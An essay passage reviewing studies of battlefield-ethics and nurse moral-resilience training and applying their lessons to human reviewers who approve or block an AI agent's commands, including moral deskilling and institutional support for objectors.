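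In late 2007, a commanding general in Iraq ordered a different kind of training, a 60-to-90-minute session on battlefield ethics. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates. Small groups watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and the leader used a script to start a discussion about looting, killing non-combatants or reporting a comrade. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the training in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

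The researchers compared an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers before the training with one of 421 soldiers three to four months after it:

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Met ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
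| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Stopped a unit member from mistreating a non-combatant | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The changes in hitting or kicking and in stopping a unit member were not statistically significant. The others were.

Stopping a comrade is the item most like a supervisor's job. Fewer soldiers did it after the training, but they also had fewer occasions to. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen mistreatment and 20 had stopped someone. Afterwards, both numbers were 12. If the soldiers who stopped someone were mostly the ones who had seen mistreatment, soldiers had become more likely to step in when they saw it. The published totals don't show whether they were, and the numbers are very small.

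All these figures depend on what soldiers chose to report. After their leaders told them what counted as misconduct, some may have been less willing to admit to it, even anonymously. The fall in reports of mistreatment by others is a little more convincing, because witnesses had less reason to hide what they saw, although they may have wanted to protect their unit.

The study also had no comparison group without the training, and its two surveys sampled different soldiers. According to MDedge, an accompanying editorial warned that soldiers' frequent arrivals and departures had made sampling difficult.

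Warner and colleagues argue that time in Iraq can't explain the improvement, because soldiers who had been there longer generally behaved worse. But less intense fighting might explain some of it. Exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in their data. About half of each sample had been attacked or ambushed during the deployment, although the second survey came about three times as far into it. This would fit a calmer period after the training, when soldiers were provoked less. It doesn't prove that the fighting eased, since soldiers who rarely left their base might never be attacked however long they stayed.

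The training may still have helped, and 90 minutes is a short time to spend for changes of this size. But even afterwards, about four in ten soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant.

### Ethical problems in field exercises

Soldiers discussing a film clip are seated and have time to think. Thompson and Jetly (2014) argue in *Battlefield ethics training* that soldiers should also practise moral decisions while tired, rushed and under stress. Their main example is Exercise Maple Guardian, a three-week exercise for Canadian troops about to leave for Afghanistan.

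During the exercise, a patrol might come across someone beating a woman, or hear that members of the Afghan security forces were stealing. Controllers checked whether soldiers responded properly and whether each level of command did its part. If not, the controllers could repeat the incident, stage a new one or stop the action to talk to the leaders. The exercise also tested what happened after a soldier reported an incident, which a test of individual soldiers would miss.

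Thompson and Jetly provide no data on whether the exercise changed anyone's conduct in Afghanistan. They also acknowledge that training people to notice moral problems could make some of them more vulnerable, at least at first. A reviewer who learns to picture the patients behind a database may do the job better but find it more distressing.

More than a decade later, there is still too little research on how well scenario training for ethical decisions works, according to Thompson, Granek and Vartanian (2026) in *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*. They do describe an experiment in which researchers observed what people did. Trainees on a course for United Nations military observers, who work unarmed, met role players acting as militia who were abusing civilians. The trainees knew they were in a study of decision-making, but not that it concerned moral choices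 or which scenario mattered to the study.

When the victims were closer, trainees reported a stronger commitment to saving lives but were no more likely to confront the militia. This gap is a good reason to be wary of studies that measure only what people say they would do. It doesn't show that the trainees lacked courage, because an unarmed observer might be right to avoid a confrontation. The experiment varied the scenario, not the training, so it can't show what the course achieved.

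Live exercises take a lot of time and staff, so Thompson and colleagues are developing immersive simulations as an alternative. They say it is uncertain whether the simulations protect people from moral harm, and whether the lessons last or carry over to real operations.

### Moral resilience programmes for nurses

Researchers have put more effort into training nurses. Many of the programmes for nurses aim to build moral resilience, the capacity to keep or restore one's integrity after moral conflict or setbacks. In *Mindful Ethical Practice and Resilience Academy*, Rushton, Swoboda and colleagues (2021) studied 192 nurses from two American hospitals who took six four-hour sessions. The nurses practised mindfulness, role play and difficult conversations, and one session was a simulation with trained actors.

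The results differed for recognition, willingness to act and recovery. Nurses' scores for moral sensitivity, the closest measure of recognition, did not change significantly. But the questionnaire was unreliable and could easily have missed an improvement, because nurses' answers to its questions were not consistent enough with each other (an alpha of 0.56, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

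Ethical confidence and moral competence increased. But the competence score was nurses' average agreement with three statements such as "I have the courage to directly face problems or opposition." Stronger agreement after a course could mean that a nurse has become braver or only feels braver.

On measures of recovery, nurses reported more resilience and fewer symptoms of depression and anger, but no significant change in burnout or moral distress. The improvements were modest. Engagement at work, for example, rose from 4.97 to 5.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, according to *What is the State of Organisational Compassion‐Based Interventions*.

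The 223 nurses in the comparison group filled in the survey only once, so their answers helped the researchers describe who had signed up, but not estimate how much the trained nurses would have changed without the course. A follow-up, *The Mindful Ethical Practice and Resilience Academy* (2023), surveyed 245 nurses and found that most improvements lasted for six months. Nurses had also reported less depersonalisation, or callousness towards other people, straight after the course, but this improvement had gone by six months. Losing it would be worrying in supervisors, because depersonalisation resembles the numbness that can be mistaken for moral endurance.

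A randomised trial at a Swedish university hospital had a better comparison. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, assigned five wards to hold a one-hour discussion of a difficult case each month and four wards to carry on as usual. Staff described the case and their feelings about it, identified which values conflicted, and discussed what they could do. Fifty-eight people completed all the surveys over six months.

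Average moral distress, on a scale from 0 to 432, fell from about 72 to 67 in the discussion wards and rose from 65 to 66 in the others. The difference was not significant. Distress was low to begin with, and the trial had fewer than the minimum of 70 people the researchers had wanted, so it could have missed a real benefit.

Staff in the discussion wards did give higher ratings to their ward's ethical climate, meaning how openly people there discussed and shared values. This result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to have treated answers from people on the same ward as independent even though they were rating the same climate.

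None of these studies involved supervisors of automated systems. The three training evaluations, in Iraq, the American hospitals and the Swedish wards, also relied on self-report, so they can't show whether anyone would refuse the patient-records script. Nurses also have more chances than reviewers to practise what they learn. In Rushton's programme, 96% had already encountered ethical situations at work. A reviewer might wait a year for one and forget the course in the meantime.

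### Moral deskilling

Machines may also take away practice that people used to get from their work. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, worry that commanders who rely on AI recommendations will suffer moral deskilling, a loss of the ability to judge what is right. They base their argument on Aristotle:

1. People acquire practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, by making such judgements repeatedly.
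2. Repeatedly accepting someone else's answer also forms a habit.
3. Systems that offer quick recommendations tempt people to accept them, especially under time pressure.
4. So people who rely on these systems may become worse at judging, even if the recommendations are good.

Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things. Practice clearly matters for technical skills, such as those Bainbridge's plant operators lost, but its effect on moral judgement is harder to test because people disagree about the right answers. Thompson, Granek and Vartanian describe an experiment in which participants imagined commanding a military camp and decided whether to admit refugees fleeing from shelling. Civilian participants were about evenly divided, while about 80% of military participants kept the refugees out. Military training and experience may explain the difference, but the experiment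 can't show which group judged better.

Pathologists sometimes dropped their own correct estimates for an AI system's wrong ones, which is some evidence that people defer to machines, although time pressure did not make them do so more often. To show that deferring becomes a habit, researchers would have to find that people also judged less carefully later, when they had no recommendation.

Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements to support their conclusion. They discuss the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza to show how fast such decisions have become, but say that assessing whether its leaders lost any skill is beyond the article's scope. To test the conclusion directly, researchers could have one group work with recommendations for six months and another without, then ask both to judge new cases alone. Because the right verdict may be disputed, they could score whether people noticed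 who might be harmed and what information was missing.

They think someone who routinely ignored a tool that improved decisions would also lack good judgement, so they don't conclude that commanders should avoid AI.

A reviewer may have less moral judgement to lose than a commander, because most of the 400 actions in a shift raise no moral question. The greater risk may be that new reviewers never acquire that judgement. Unlike an engineer who ran databases for ten years, someone whose first job is to approve an agent's commands has never had to explain to customers why their data disappeared. A study that measured only declines in judgement would miss this problem.

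### What could replace the lost practice

One way to preserve judgement is to keep using it during the work. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article about the Australian military, describes artillery crews who let a computer calculate firing data but check it by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. Reviewers couldn't check 400 actions a shift this way, but they could check the few that might cause irreversible harm.

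The article also recommends training scenarios in which an AI system gives plausible but flawed advice. These would help people recognise problems, much as planted errors do, but wouldn't necessarily help them to object.

Reviewers could practise refusing commands under pressure. A trainer would tell the reviewer what is wrong with a command, so the reviewer wouldn't have to find the problem. A colleague would then play an engineer who says that the customer is waiting and that the reviewer's last five objections were groundless. The reviewer would have to hold the command, explain why in a sentence or two and take it to someone who can settle the matter. In some rounds, the engineer should have a good answer and the reviewer should give way, so that the exercise doesn't teach stubbornness.

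Reviewers could also discuss real cases once a month, as the Swedish wards did. Before they learn how each case ended, they should write down what they would have done. The cases should include some that a colleague rightly approved despite doubts. An hour of this would replace about 50 reviews per person, less than 1% of a month's work.

These ideas are extrapolated from soldiers and nurses. An employer that tries them could test whether they change what reviewers do, using the patient-records script or something like it.

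### The objection that training shifts responsibility

Training people to cope with moral distress does not remove the institutional obstacle that causes it. Successful training may teach them to tolerate what they should refuse, and managers will hear fewer complaints. If the training fails, managers can blame the people for not being resilient enough. Either way, the institution can say it has acted without changing the quota or hiring anyone.

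A Canadian soldier's experience in Bosnia supports this objection. He had to watch armed men kill women and children, and he told researchers that he had training and weapons but "there's absolutely nothing you can do." A course in moral resilience might have helped him afterwards, but it couldn't have given him permission to intervene.

The research on healthcare workers fits the objection. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) found 32 studies of attempts to influence moral distress. Twenty-seven worked with individuals or teams, and only five with the whole organisation. Only one tried to remove a cause of distress before it arose, while the others tried to help people around the time of a difficult event or afterwards.

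This count covers what researchers have evaluated, which may differ from what hospitals do. It would leave out a hospital that hired more nurses to shorten waiting times, because Lang-Illievich and colleagues included only structured programmes aimed at moral distress. They also point out that the gaps reflect missing evidence rather than failed organisational change.

There are other signs that training alone is not enough. The staff who led the Swedish discussions could have had monthly feedback meetings but chose to have only two, because their wards were short of staff. In *Struggling to cope in an unknown realm*, an interview study of Swedish hospital workers during the pandemic, people who suffered in silence found that it wore down their integrity over time. They often considered teamwork and readiness to intervene more successful. An employer that trains people to endure quietly may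 therefore be teaching the less successful response.

Rushton accepts much of this objection. *Johns Hopkins program reduces nurse burnout by boosting 'ethical confidence'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports her view that one-time programmes won't have lasting benefits and that turnover will probably stay high unless hospitals address the causes of nurses' moral suffering.

The best reply to the objection is that some burden remains however well an institution designs the work, and people are better off prepared for it. Suppose a reviewer has 12 minutes for each action, full authority to refuse and a helpful manager. An agent proposes sending patient records to a university, and the patients' consent forms are ambiguous about whether they cover this use. The reviewer still has to decide whether to hold up research that might save lives. Some decisions will also turn out badly even though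 the reviewer took every reasonable step.

That justifies training people for the burden that remains after the employer has removed what it can, but not training them to put up with 72 seconds for a script that takes ten minutes to read.

An employer can also check whether a course has taught people to tolerate wrongs, by recording their objections as well as their distress. If both fall while the work stays the same, people are probably putting up with more. It is a better result if distress falls because their objections now lead to changes. Rushton's team measured distress but not objections, so we can't tell from its results which of these happened.

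### Support for people who intervene

Training someone to object is of little use if nothing happens when they do. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* calls for overrides that work, logs that others can inspect and enforceable rules about who decides. These demands concern lethal force, but they suit a reviewer too. A refused command should stay blocked until someone with no stake in the deadline has looked at it. An employer can justify this without a trial, because it already expects the reviewer to answer for what gets through.

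Managers could use the method of Exercise Maple Guardian to test whether reviewers' authority is real. They could have a reviewer raise a serious concern about a planted command, then track how the concern is handled further up the chain. If a team leader overrules it without reading it, the team leader needs training rather than the reviewer.

People who object also need protection. Thompson and Jetly warn that soldiers who raise moral concerns about their comrades may face bullying, and want training programmes to address this openly. Reviewers are at risk mostly when they are wrong. The conscientious reviewer in the earlier example makes 880 groundless stops a year. If only 1% of these lead to a formal complaint, the reviewer will face about nine a year, while many of the 33 justified stops may go unnoticed because no harm occurred. A manager who goes by complaints would discipline the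 reviewer for doing the job properly. It would be fairer to judge each stop by what was on the screen at the time.

The Swedish interviews suggest that sharing a difficult decision can make it easier to object. To keep responsibility clear, a reviewer could ask a colleague for advice on a doubtful command but still make the final decision, and both could record their reasons.

Research on other kinds of organisational support mostly offers advice rather than tests of what works. *When Ethics Hurts*, a review of research on emergency nurses, finds that the most discussed remedies are safe staffing, lower workloads and adequate resources. *The Role of Leadership in Supporting and Mitigating Moral Distress in Nursing* includes recommendations that leaders talk openly with staff about distress, identify its causes and act on them. *Building Resilience*, a study of nurses who care for older patients,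 recommends structured debriefing together with adequate staffing but does not test either.

Debriefing is probably most useful for people who acted well and still failed. The trainee observers who couldn't save the role-played victims judged themselves harshly despite their good intentions. After a serious miss, someone could go through the record with the reviewer and distinguish what the reviewer could have known at the time from what became clear later. This conversation should be separate from any disciplinary investigation, or the reviewer will have good reason to say as little as possible.
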